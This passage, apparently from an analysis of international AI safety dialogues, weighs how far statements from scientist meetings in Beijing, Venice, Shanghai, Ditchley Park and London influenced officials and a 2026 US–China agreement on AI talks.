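The statements might gain influence through signatories such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. She signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. She may have held that view anyway. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cites the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, which is some evidence that international officials read them.

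Official policy came closest to matching one of the dialogues in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, the threat that the London scientists had discussed a month earlier. The timing is weak evidence of influence. Tsinghua AIR posted the London text on 27 May, after the summit, though officials could have seen it sooner. Anthropic's Mythos model was also prominent in the Chinese debate by then, so the scientists and the two governments may have been reacting to the same advances in AI.
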